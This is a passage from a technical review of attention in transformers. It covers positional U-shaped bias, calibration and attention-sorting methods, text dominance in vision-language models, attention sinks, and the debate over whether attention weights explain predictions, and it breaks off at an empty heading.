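Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before training. The derivation starts from a transformer with random weights, where queries and keys are unrelated, so all logits are close to zero and the softmax spreads attention evenly. Token i can attend to i tokens, including itself, and gives each a weight of 1/i. These weights form the matrix M.

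The model leaves out feed-forward blocks and normalization, which move nothing between positions. It also ignores the effect that changing a token has on the attention weights themselves, because that effect vanishes in a wide network with random weights. What remains of each layer is a mixture of the token's own hidden state, which the residual stream carries forward, and the average over all available tokens:

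N = (1 − α) I + α M

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and α is the share that comes from attention. Applying H layers means raising N to the power H, and the last row of the result gives how much each input token influences the last one. The table shows the arithmetic for the four-word example with α = 0.5.

| Influence on "loudly" | The | dog | barked | loudly |
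|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, with the residual stream | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

One layer of even attention has no position bias. The second layer averages over averages that already include the first word, "The", so that word ends up with more than half of the influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proved that attention alone shifts all influence towards the first token as layers are added, but this did not explain the advantage at the end of the input. That advantage comes from the residual stream, which preserves part of the last word's own hidden state ("loudly") at every layer.

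For long inputs, Chowdhury replaces the token's number with its relative position x, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With attention only, the influence at position x is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

The logarithm grows without limit towards the start of the input. Adding the residual stream turns this curve into a weighted sum of such curves, one for each number of layers in which the information went through attention, plus a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token.

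Chowdhury calls the middle a "factorial dead zone" because (H−1)! is enormous in a deep network. That description is accurate only without the residual stream. For 24 layers, the formula for attention alone gives an influence of about 10⁻²⁶ halfway through the input, compared with 1 if influence were spread evenly. With the residual stream and α = 0.5, the influence there is about 10⁻⁴, which is still low but far less extreme.

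To test the theory, Chowdhury gave Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, random weights and measured how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens affected the output at the last position. The predicted and measured curves had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as the theory predicts, because rotating a random vector leaves it just as random. RoPE is therefore not the source of the U-shape in an untrained network, though it could still do harm after training, when queries and keys are no longer random.

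The U-shape remained after pretraining and became deeper. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence rose from about 100 with random weights to about 1,000 after training. GPT-2 behaved similarly.

The theory explains the advantage at the beginning better than the one at the end. In the formula, influence keeps falling until just before the last token, so the lowest point is next to the end, as with "barked" in the table. Models should therefore use a document that finishes 50 tokens before the end less well than one in the middle, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Training has to account for the rest of the advantage at the end, and Chowdhury did observe that in the pretrained model this advantage extended over the last 10–15% of the tokens.

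The theory also concerns influence through the whole network, not attention weights. In the untrained model, the last token's attention weights are even, so a U-shape in the weights, like the one Hsieh and colleagues measured, must come from training. Chowdhury also acknowledges that a gradient in a model with half a billion parameters doesn't measure accuracy. The largest models had small gaps in the test by Li and colleagues, which suggests that training can largely overcome the initial disadvantage.

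### Calibration: subtracting the position part

Hsieh and colleagues tried to correct the trained bias directly. They began with questions that the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model got wrong when the answer was in the middle of 20 documents. In 74% of these cases, the document most similar to the wrong response was among the ten that received the most attention, compared with 50% by chance. This is only a correlation, but it suggested that reducing the bias might improve the answers.

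Their method starts from the dummy-document subtraction, which left 0.020 for the middle document and 0.005 for the front one in the earlier invented example.

These differences rank documents far better than raw attention does. With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, raw attention placed the right document among the top three in 20.5% of cases, slightly above the 15% expected from random ranking. The differences did so in 68.3% of cases, compared with 40.1% when the model was asked whether each document was relevant. Vicuna's attention evidently did reflect which document was relevant, but this was obscured by the effect of position.

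To change the answers, Hsieh and colleagues then redistribute the attention during generation. A softmax turns the differences into shares, and its temperature controls how unequal they are. At a temperature of 0.01, the differences of 0.020 and 0.005 become shares of 82% and 18%. If the two documents are equally long, attention on the middle one rises from 0.030 to 0.065 and attention on the front one falls from 0.050 to 0.015. Tokens within each document keep their relative weights, and the total attention on the documents stays the same.

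Calibrating the attention weights raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the answer was in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues tested Vicuna and Tulu 2 7B on two question sets with 10 or 20 documents, and the calibrated model did better in 22 of 24 comparisons. Since calibration changed only the attention weights, the gains are good evidence that bias in those weights caused part of the errors, at least in 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

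The correction requires one additional pass through the model for each position of the dummy document, or about 20 passes for 20 documents. Removing the bias can also hurt performance when position carries real information, for example if a search engine has already put the best results first.

### Attention sorting needs more than one pass

Reordering the documents in a prompt takes less compute than changing the model's weights. Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, measures how much attention each document gets as the model produces its first token, then reorders the prompt so that the documents with the most attention come last. Repeating this, typically five times, gradually moves the relevant document to the end, but the model must process the whole prompt again each time.

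If the repetitions are necessary only because position distorts the measurements, one pass with corrected measurements should work as well as several. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* tested this on prompts of about 28,000 tokens. To estimate the effect of position without a dummy document, the correction assumes that nearly all documents in the prompt are irrelevant, discards the few with the most attention, and fits a curve to the attention the rest receive.

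| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One pass | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One pass, corrected | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five passes | 95.5% | 70.7% |

Correction could not help the first model, because a single uncorrected pass already moved the relevant document almost to the end. The second model strongly favours text near the end of the input. Correction helped it, but closed only 37% of the gap between one pass and five. An automated research system ran the experiments and wrote the paper, with light human editing, and it chose its settings using the same questions on which it reports results. That would tend to make the correction look better than it is, so the shortfall is probably real for this model. The reason is unclear. The estimated curve may be too crude, or the model may read a document better once that document is closer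 to the end. Correcting the first measurement could not reproduce that second effect.

### The same correction in search

Calibration has worked more consistently in dense retrieval, which represents each passage as one vector and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. An embedding model usually takes this vector from a single pooling token at the start or end of the passage. If that token attends mostly to the opening, later sentences contribute little to the vector. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) introduced a correction that splits the passage into blocks and gives each block the same total attention. Unlike the method of Hsieh and colleagues, it needs no dummy passes and does not estimate relevance.

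Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, found that full equalization goes too far. They added a strength λ between 0 and 1:

new weight = λ × equalized weight + (1 − λ) × original weight

The table shows results for the embedding model bge-m3, with blocks of 128 tokens and the correction applied in the second half of the layers. The maximum score is 100, and scores are higher when the right passage ranks nearer the top of the first ten results.

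| Strength | Answer at beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
| 1 | 77.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 |

At full strength, the scores are almost equal, mainly because the model gets worse at finding answers at the beginning. Half strength keeps most of that ability and still improves results at later positions. The same setting, without retuning, reduced the dependence on position in two models across 10 languages and 31 subject areas. Overall retrieval quality improved or hardly changed, and encoding took 6–9% longer.

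These figures come from a version that leaves the pooling token's attention to itself unchanged. In gte-multilingual-base, another embedding model, this token places 0.80 to 0.89 of its attention on itself in the middle layers, much like an attention sink. Cutting a share of 0.85 to one sixth would multiply all other weights by 5.6, an increase unrelated to position. When Michail and colleagues fixed this share at 0.3 in bge-m3 and equalized the rest at full strength, the average score fell by 10.4 points.

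In their results, bge-m3 and gte-multilingual-base favour the beginning of a passage, even though both are encoders without a causal mask. The mask therefore can't be the only source of such a preference.

### Later image tokens

In vision-language models, position bias affects which parts of a picture survive when developers remove image tokens to save computation. FastV, a common pruning method, keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention in an early layer. In LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model, the tilt towards later tokens makes FastV favour the bottom of the picture. Zhao and colleagues describe this tilt with an exponential curve:

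b(x) = μ e^(σx)

Here x runs from 0 for the first image token to 1 for the last, μ sets the overall level, and σ measures the strength of the bias. On one set of questions about photographs, σ was 0.91, so the last token received about 2.5 times as much attention as the first. Pruning magnified the bias. For how often FastV kept each token, the same kind of curve had a σ of 2.56, which means FastV kept the last token about 13 times as often as the first.

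The correction divides each token's attention by the curve's value at that position. Suppose a patch at the top receives attention of 0.0024 and the curve's value there is 0.0016, while a patch at the bottom receives 0.0040 and the curve's value there is also 0.0040. The corrected scores are 1.5 and 1.0, so the top patch now ranks higher. After such a correction, both values of σ were close to zero.

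With 128 image tokens left, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6 on ten benchmarks with ordinary FastV and 61.7 with the fitted curve, compared with 63.1 without pruning. Dividing by the raw average attention at each position instead of the smooth curve gave only 59.8, perhaps because that average is noisy. Computing the scores without RoPE lowered the result to 58.4, which is further evidence that the rotation is not the only cause of the bias. Zhao and colleagues also discarded the blank padding that makes pictures square, since it attracts attention as a sink does, which raised the score to 62.5. Gains were smaller for some other pruning methods and for the 13-billion-parameter model.

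The correction changes which tokens FastV keeps but doesn't change how the model attends to them afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that the bias makes attention a poor guide for pruning, but it doesn't show that the bias harms a model that processes the whole image.

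## Why do vision-language models favour text over images?

In most vision-language models that researchers have measured, the average text token gets far more attention than the average image token. Researchers call this text dominance. Much of the gap arises because an image usually takes up many more tokens than the question about it, so the attention it gets is divided among more tokens. But token counts alone wouldn't explain why a false caption can also make models misreport what a video shows. Most of the measurements come from open-weight models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters.

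### How an image joins the text

In a typical vision-language model, a projector converts the vision encoder's patch vectors into the format of the language model's tokens. The language model then processes image and text as one sequence, applying the same query, key and value matrices to both kinds of token. *Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant design. The image often comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from attending to the question. The model has to select the relevant visual information through attention from the question and answer tokens.

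LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 tokens, while Qwen2.5-VL uses more tokens for larger images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images, Wu and colleagues counted an average of 3,584 image tokens and 119 text tokens per question for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The language model also trains on more data than the vision encoder, usually trillions of text tokens before it receives any images.

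### Text against images, video, audio and graphs

Wu and colleagues measured text dominance in ten combinations of model and benchmark. They averaged the attention from generated tokens to input tokens over all heads, separately for the first two, middle two and last two layers. The table shows the results in the last two layers for seven of the ten combinations. A dominance index above 1 means that text received more attention per token than images did.

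| Model | Other input | Text tokens | Other tokens | Attention on text | Dominance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 119 | 3,584 | 45.6% | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image | 117 | 576 | 71.6% | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 34 | 3,584 | 44.8% | 87.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Video | 15 | 2,339 | 49.1% | 157.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Audio | 71 | 80 | 50.7% | 1.2 |
| ChatTS-14B | Time series | 67 | 33 | 92.4% | 3.5 |
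| GraphGPT-7B | Graph | 597 | 25 | 86.0% | 0.2 |

The other three are image models. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL have late-layer indices of 26.0 and 24.5, so the imbalance persists in larger models. In both, the index is highest in the middle layers, at 55.0 and 92.2. The published figure for Kimi-VL-A3B is 28.4, but this looks like an error, because the per-token averages in the same paper give 2.8.

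Text dominance typically grows in deeper layers. Only graph tokens receive more attention than text tokens. Wu and colleagues attribute this to graph tokens being few and rich in information.

### The index grows with the number of image tokens

The dominance index is the product of two ratios:

index = (attention on text / attention on image) × (image tokens / text tokens)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images, the index is (0.456 / 0.544) × (3,584 / 118.6) = 25.3. The published figure of 33.1 is higher because Wu and colleagues average the per-token attention over questions before dividing, which gives short questions more influence. The image as a whole receives more attention than the text, so the apparent dominance of text comes entirely from the second ratio, the number of image tokens divided by the number of text tokens. The index would equal 1 only if the question and all its answer options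 together received 3.2% of the attention.

The efficiency index, which is 14.2 here, has the same problem.

The index also makes comparisons between models less reliable. ChatTS and GraphGPT put the largest shares of attention on text, yet their indices are among the lowest. VideoLLaMA3 splits its attention almost evenly, but it has the highest index because its questions average only 15 tokens.

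He, Liao and colleagues argue in *Diagnosing the Curse* (ICLR 2026) that higher image resolution inflates such indices. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 to 896 pixels on each side. Each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the number of image tokens rises from 16 to 1,024. If the question has 100 tokens and attention always splits evenly between text and image, the index rises from 0.16 to 10.24, even though the image's share of attention stays the same. Their alternative measure compares inputs with similar token counts and gives more weight to layers that contribute to correct answers. With this measure, the spurious growth disappeared. It makes comparisons between resolutions fairer, but it can't determine how much attention a model should give an image.

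The same problem affects an experiment that Wu and colleagues designed to find the cause of text dominance. They repeated the audio, time-series or graph tokens ten times, which adds length but almost no information. The index rose from 1.2 to 8.7 for audio, from 3.5 to 16.3 for time series and from 0.2 to 1.4 for graphs. They infer that redundant tokens dilute attention. However, if one head attends only to the image and another only to the text, each input gets half the attention on average. With 100 text tokens, the index is then 5 for 500 image tokens and 50 for 5,000, although each head still attends to the same input. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a change in how the model treats the input from a change in the number of tokens.

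Wu and colleagues also removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro was 33.2% with the full image, 33.7% when they kept the tokens that had received the most attention inside the vision encoder, and 30.3% when they kept a random tenth. Both ways of choosing tokens lowered the dominance index from 15.6 to 3.5, so a lower index doesn't by itself mean better answers. The result also suggests that most image tokens are redundant for these questions. If so, low average attention per image token may do little harm, provided the few useful patches get enough.

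### Do models ignore images when images matter?

Giving images little attention would be reasonable if the model did so only when they were irrelevant. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues sorted MMMU-Pro questions by dominance index in LLaVA-1.5-7B, divided them into five equal groups, and compared accuracy with and without the image. In the group with the lowest index, accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. In the group with the highest index, it was 30% with the image and 10% without it. They conclude that the model neglects images most when they are most important.

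The last result can also support the opposite conclusion. If removing the image lowers accuracy by 20 points, the model must have been using it, despite the high index. Question length may also explain the pattern. LLaVA-1.5 always has 576 image tokens, so if text receives 60% of the attention, the index is 14.4 for a 60-token question and 4.3 for a 200-token question. Short questions, such as "Which structure is labelled B?", probably depend more on the picture. The test may also be small. The accuracies are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions per group, which would make the 20-point difference four questions. Wu and colleagues give no error bars and advise caution because they tested only one model on one benchmark.

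Conflicting inputs provide more direct evidence, because the answer shows which input the model followed. For *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) collected 658 short videos in which a visible object makes a sound, such as a ringing church bell. They asked four models one question about the picture and one about the sound. Adding a false caption, such as "Vehicle" for a video without one, made all four much less accurate. Adding 10,000 random text tokens after the question lowered accuracy by roughly 15–20% in the three models that could accept such long inputs. Since random text contains no competing answer, long text evidently reduces accuracy even when it isn't misleading.

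Inputs other than text could also dominate. When Chen, Chakka and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with an unrelated one, Google's closed model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered questions about the picture as accurately as before, but its accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1% and 4%.

*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) tested 20 models on 2,000 samples in which text and image contradict each other. Most models favoured the text, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 did not. The Qwen2.5-VL family has dominance indices of 24 to 33 for images, so a high index does not reliably predict which input a model will follow.

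A model's preference for text or images also varies from case to case. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that models follow an input less often as their uncertainty about it rises relative to the other. A test that pairs clear captions with difficult pictures will therefore make a model look more biased towards text than it is. To correct for this, the paper measures a model's bias by estimating the relative uncertainty at which it follows both inputs equally often.

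### Image keys may be harder for queries to match

One possible cause of text dominance is that image keys match the queries poorly, which would lower the image tokens' attention logits. In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that queries come from a language model trained mainly on text, while image keys come from a vision encoder through a projector. The model applies the same key matrix to text and image tokens, but this doesn't make the resulting keys similar.

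One study compared image and text keys using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero if two sets of vectors come from the same distribution. At the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the discrepancy between image and text keys ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.09 between two subsets of keys of the same type. The separation persisted in later layers.

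The clear difference between image and text keys doesn't show that queries lie closer to the text keys. A head that retrieves visual information might benefit from a clear separation, because its queries could then match image keys and little else. The evidence is correlational, although Zheng and colleagues developed a training method that narrows the separation.

Zhang and colleagues measured the attention logits in Qwen3-VL-8B while it generated the first token of its answers to science questions. The average logit was higher for text tokens than for image tokens in every layer, by a factor of about 2.5 overall. Adding image tokens doesn't automatically lower their average logit, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the dominance index.

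The factor of 2.5 means little, however, because the softmax depends on differences between logits. Logits of 2.5 and 1 have a ratio of 2.5, while 12.5 and 11 have a ratio of 1.14, but both pairs give the text token 4.5 times as much weight as the image token. The direction of the gap is more informative because it supports the idea that queries match text better on average, at least in this model and in LLaVA-1.6-7B, where Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. A few relevant patches can still have very high logits even when the average over all patches is low.

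The type of input can't be the whole explanation either, because the meaning of the text also matters. *MEDSYN* (2026), a benchmark of complex clinical cases, replaced the written clinical evidence with random text. This narrowed the gap in attention per token between text and image in Lingshu, a medical vision-language model. That alone isn't evidence of bias, because a model should give less attention to random text. But removing or randomizing the text also improved performance in all three models tested, which means that coherent clinical text had been drawing them away from more useful images.

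### Long reasoning leaves less attention for the image

A model that reasons at length before answering adds text that can draw attention away from the image. If every token received equal attention, 1,000 image tokens would get 91% of it after a 100-token question, but only 32% after another 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

Measured attention to the image falls as the model generates more text. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. This happened on all four benchmarks, and larger models tended to have higher peaks. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports that attention to the image had dropped significantly after about 20% of the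 tokens.

These observations can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of harder questions. *More Thinking, Less Seeing* (2025) therefore changed the reasoning length by steering the model's hidden states. Longer reasoning reduced attention to the image and increased attention to the instruction, particularly its end. The paper suggests this may increase hallucination.

A model may not need to attend to the image as much once it has written down the relevant details. For example, after writing that a bar in a chart stands at 40, it can finish the calculation from that text. The reduced attention matters if the text is wrong or incomplete.

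*More Thought, Less Accuracy* (2025) tested two ways to draw a model's attention back to the image during reasoning. One reinserted the image at regular intervals, and the other inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both sharply increased attention on the image and improved the model's reasoning. The sentence adds only text, which would have slightly reduced attention on the image if dilution were the only cause. What the model is writing about evidently affects its attention too, and the decline can be partly reversed without new visual input.

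*More Thought, Less Accuracy* calls this forgetting the fundamental cause of the models' limited success at visual reasoning, but the experiment does not establish this. An inserted image also benefits from being recent, and a reminder might make the reasoning more careful in other ways.

### Some image attention goes to empty patches

Even the attention an image receives may go to patches that contain nothing useful. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention weights to the same few patches, most of them background, whether the current word was "knife" or "cup".

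These patches are attention sinks much like the first token. They have massive activations in channels 1,415 and 2,533, the same channels as the first token in Llama 2, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5-7B is based. The mechanism therefore probably comes from the language model. Kang and colleagues identified visual sinks by dividing the activation in these channels by the root mean square of the whole hidden state and setting a threshold of 20. The largest possible value is 64 for a hidden state with 4,096 entries.

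Preventing text tokens from attending to the visual sinks barely changed the model's performance, but preventing them from attending to an equal number of random patches caused a significant drop. Despite their large attention weights, the sinks also added much less to the hidden states of text tokens than other patches did.

If some of the 54.4% of attention that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives to images goes to such patches, the model uses images less than this figure suggests. But the text may also contain a sink, often the first token, and Wu and colleagues' published procedure doesn't exclude sinks. As an invented example, suppose a single text token held 0.30 of the 0.456 that goes to text. Excluding it would lower the dominance index calculated above from 25.3 to 8.7. Sinks can therefore make either input look more important than it is. They explain why some attention on an image is wasted, but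 not why a model would prefer text.

### Many questions don't require the image

Training may also do little to teach models to use images. The usual objective rewards a correct answer whether the model got it from the picture or guessed it from the question. Zhang and colleagues report that their model remained surprisingly accurate when they removed the images, which suggests that such guesses are often right.

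*Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in two datasets that ask for a speaker's intent, such as joking or complaining, from a transcript, video and audio. Mistral-7B, a language model that received only the transcripts, classified 82.9% of the first dataset correctly, while the best of the small multimodal models reached 72.8%. This comparison is unfair because Mistral is much larger, so a better test is to compare the same model with and without video. GPT-4o scored 60.4% from transcripts alone and 59.5% with six video frames added, while Claude 3 scored 57.7% and 59.1%. With 445 test clips, each of these figures has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the frames made no measurable difference.

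Mullick and colleagues also masked different combinations of inputs to find the smallest one that sufficed for each clip. In the first dataset, text alone was enough for 70% of clips, and 91% required text either alone or with another input. Video alone was the best choice for only 4%. When they removed the examples with the strongest textual bias, the first dataset shrank by more than 70% and accuracy fell in all models. Some decline was inevitable because this removed many of the easiest examples.

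*MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (2025), a position paper, cites work that found a similar imbalance in video question answering by scoring each input's contribution.

Such datasets can hide text dominance, because a model that ignores the video still scores well. It is harder to establish whether they also cause it, since developers of general vision-language models train on much broader data. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* traces differences in preference to training data and model size. That would help explain why Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 behaved differently from most other models, even though they have the same basic design.

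### Hallucinations with attention on the image

Zheng and Zhang (2025) found in *Modality Bias in LVLMs* that vision-language models can hallucinate while favouring either the text or the image, depending on the task. They measured attention on the instruction and on the image in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, using everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. When the models gave a wrong yes-or-no answer about whether an object was present, they attended mostly to the text. When they described a picture and included an object that wasn't there, they attended mostly to the image and neglected the instruction.

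Zheng and Zhang conclude that neglecting either the image or the text can cause hallucination. But their averages cover only hallucinated words, so the difference in attention between the two tasks may come from the tasks themselves rather than the errors. Describing a picture probably requires more attention to the image than answering a question about a named object, whether or not the output is correct. Still, a model can invent an object while most of its attention is on the picture, so raising attention to the image during generation may not prevent every hallucination.

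## Do attention weights show what the model used?

As attention sinks show, a token's effect on a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. That output then passes through many more heads and layers before the model produces a word. A token with a small weight may therefore affect the answer more than one with a large weight. To find out what a model used, researchers have to measure more than the weights, or change the weights and see whether the answer changes.

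### Large weights on short vectors

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "dog" a weight of 0.1, with the invented values below.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.09, 0) | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| dog | 0.1 | (4, 3) | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.31, 0.30) | | 1.00 |

"Dog" has a ninth of the first token's attention weight but adds a vector more than five times as long. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed the length of this added vector as a better measure of what a token contributes. They found that separator tokens in BERT get large weights but contribute little, because their value vectors tend to be shortest where their weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Frequent words also had shorter value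 vectors, though attention weights hardly depended on frequency. BERT evidently reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

Length ignores direction, however. The first token's vector points partly against the head's output, so it makes that output shorter. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this with the measure in the last column:

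contribution = weight × (length of value / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

The contributions sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures by scoring the tokens of a text with each one, setting the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, and recording how much perplexity rose. In four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their measure was best at finding the tokens whose removal raised perplexity the most, and raw attention weights were worst. They left sink tokens out of the main test because including them would have further disadvantaged raw attention. However, the test favours measures that include the value vector, because it removes tokens by zeroing that vector.

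A sink's contribution to a head's output isn't always negligible, either. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the first token's value vector in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The median was between 0.05 and 0.30 times the typical length in the same head. If a sink has a weight of 0.9, the other tokens together can add at most about 0.1 typical lengths to the output. The sink adds 0.045 at the lower end of the measured range but 0.27 at the upper end, which is more than all the others combined.

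The sink's vector also tended to point slightly away from the others. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks suppress information instead of just absorbing spare attention. In the example, the first token shortens the output from 0.50 to 0.43. Suppression is compatible with the no-op explanation, since opposing the other tokens' vectors also reduces a head's output, but it means that a sink's value vector does affect the output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that these short vectors have a consistent structure.

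### The 2019 dispute

The debate over whether attention explains predictions began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. They argued that if attention explained a prediction faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

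Neither was generally true. They ranked the words by attention and by how strongly a small change to each word would affect the output, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. In a recurrent network, the correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, it was about 0.65 for both. The recurrent network probably scored lower because its hidden state at each word contains information from the surrounding words.

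Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative film review, attention highlighted "waste", but randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They also searched for different weights that would give the same prediction, and found a set that highlighted "was" instead. Such alternatives existed for many texts, but not for patient records that clearly indicated diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction.

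Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their conclusion from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had to produce them. A classifier with two possible answers also reduces perhaps 179 weights to one number, so it's unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

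They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. If a task doesn't need attention, shuffling the weights is a weak test of whether they explain the model's output.

Next, they trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. For film reviews, one such model scored 0.905 and the original scored 0.902, even though their weights were nearly as different as possible. The same training setting lowered the score for diabetes to 0.690.

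They also gave the weights from each model to a simple classifier that sees one word at a time. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this classifier too.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

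The original weights helped most, while the alternative weights did worse than uniform weights on film reviews. On another medical task, distinguishing types of anemia, the original and alternative weights did equally well.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Trained attention contains information about which words matter, but other attention maps may fit the same prediction. An attention map can also make sense to a person without describing how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish these two properties as plausibility and faithfulness.

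*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such alternative models for question answering and inference between sentences, but could not get them to attend differently. Whether attention weights show what the model used may therefore depend partly on the task. Transformers also make attention harder to interpret because their layers repeatedly mix information between tokens. By the middle of the network, the position of "dog" also holds information from other words, so attention to that position is not attention to "dog" alone.

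### Blocking the image at chosen words

Blocking attention during generation is a more direct test. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) gave models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle. The models had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, in a fixed format that began "The fruit in the image is". Average attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the numerical answer. When the instruction reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too.

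To test whether the peaks mattered, Gupta and colleagues zeroed attention to the image at selected words. When only the current token is blocked, it may still get visual information from tokens between the image and the answer. Total blocking therefore also stops those tokens from attending to the image. The table shows the percentage of fruits that models named correctly.

| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
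|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Current token, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, at the introductory words | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Attention to the image clearly mattered when the models wrote the fruit's name, but not while they wrote the introduction. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, blocking attention to the image from every token did much more harm than blocking it from the current token alone, so a lot of visual information must have arrived indirectly. A low attention weight on the image when a model answers is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the image.

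The errors fell into four groups:

- **Leakage:** The model took a noun from the puzzle, as in "The fruit in the image is money". This affected 50–60% of the smallest model's responses.
- **Guessing:** The model named a common fruit. LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered "banana" for about 60% of the pictures, and some of these guesses were correct.
- **Denial:** The model claimed that there was no fruit, which was especially common in Qwen2.5-VL 7B.
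- **Recovery:** The Qwen models sometimes started with a wrong or negative answer and corrected it once the block ended.

Leakage and denial also explain why the smallest model, oddly, did worse when the researchers blocked only the current token. These errors were more frequent under the partial block, and they always count as wrong, while a guess is sometimes right.

The instruction mattered at the transition between tasks. When Gupta and colleagues blocked it there, LLaVA-OneVision 7B still named the fruit, but the share of responses that answered the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%.

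The first token received about 30% of the attention in one LLaVA-OneVision 7B example, yet blocking it throughout raised the model's fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%. This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose models broke down when the first tokens were removed from the cache. The softmax may explain the difference. Removing a token from the cache increases all the other weights, whereas Gupta and colleagues describe setting weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the others unchanged.

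### Boosting attention when the model needs it

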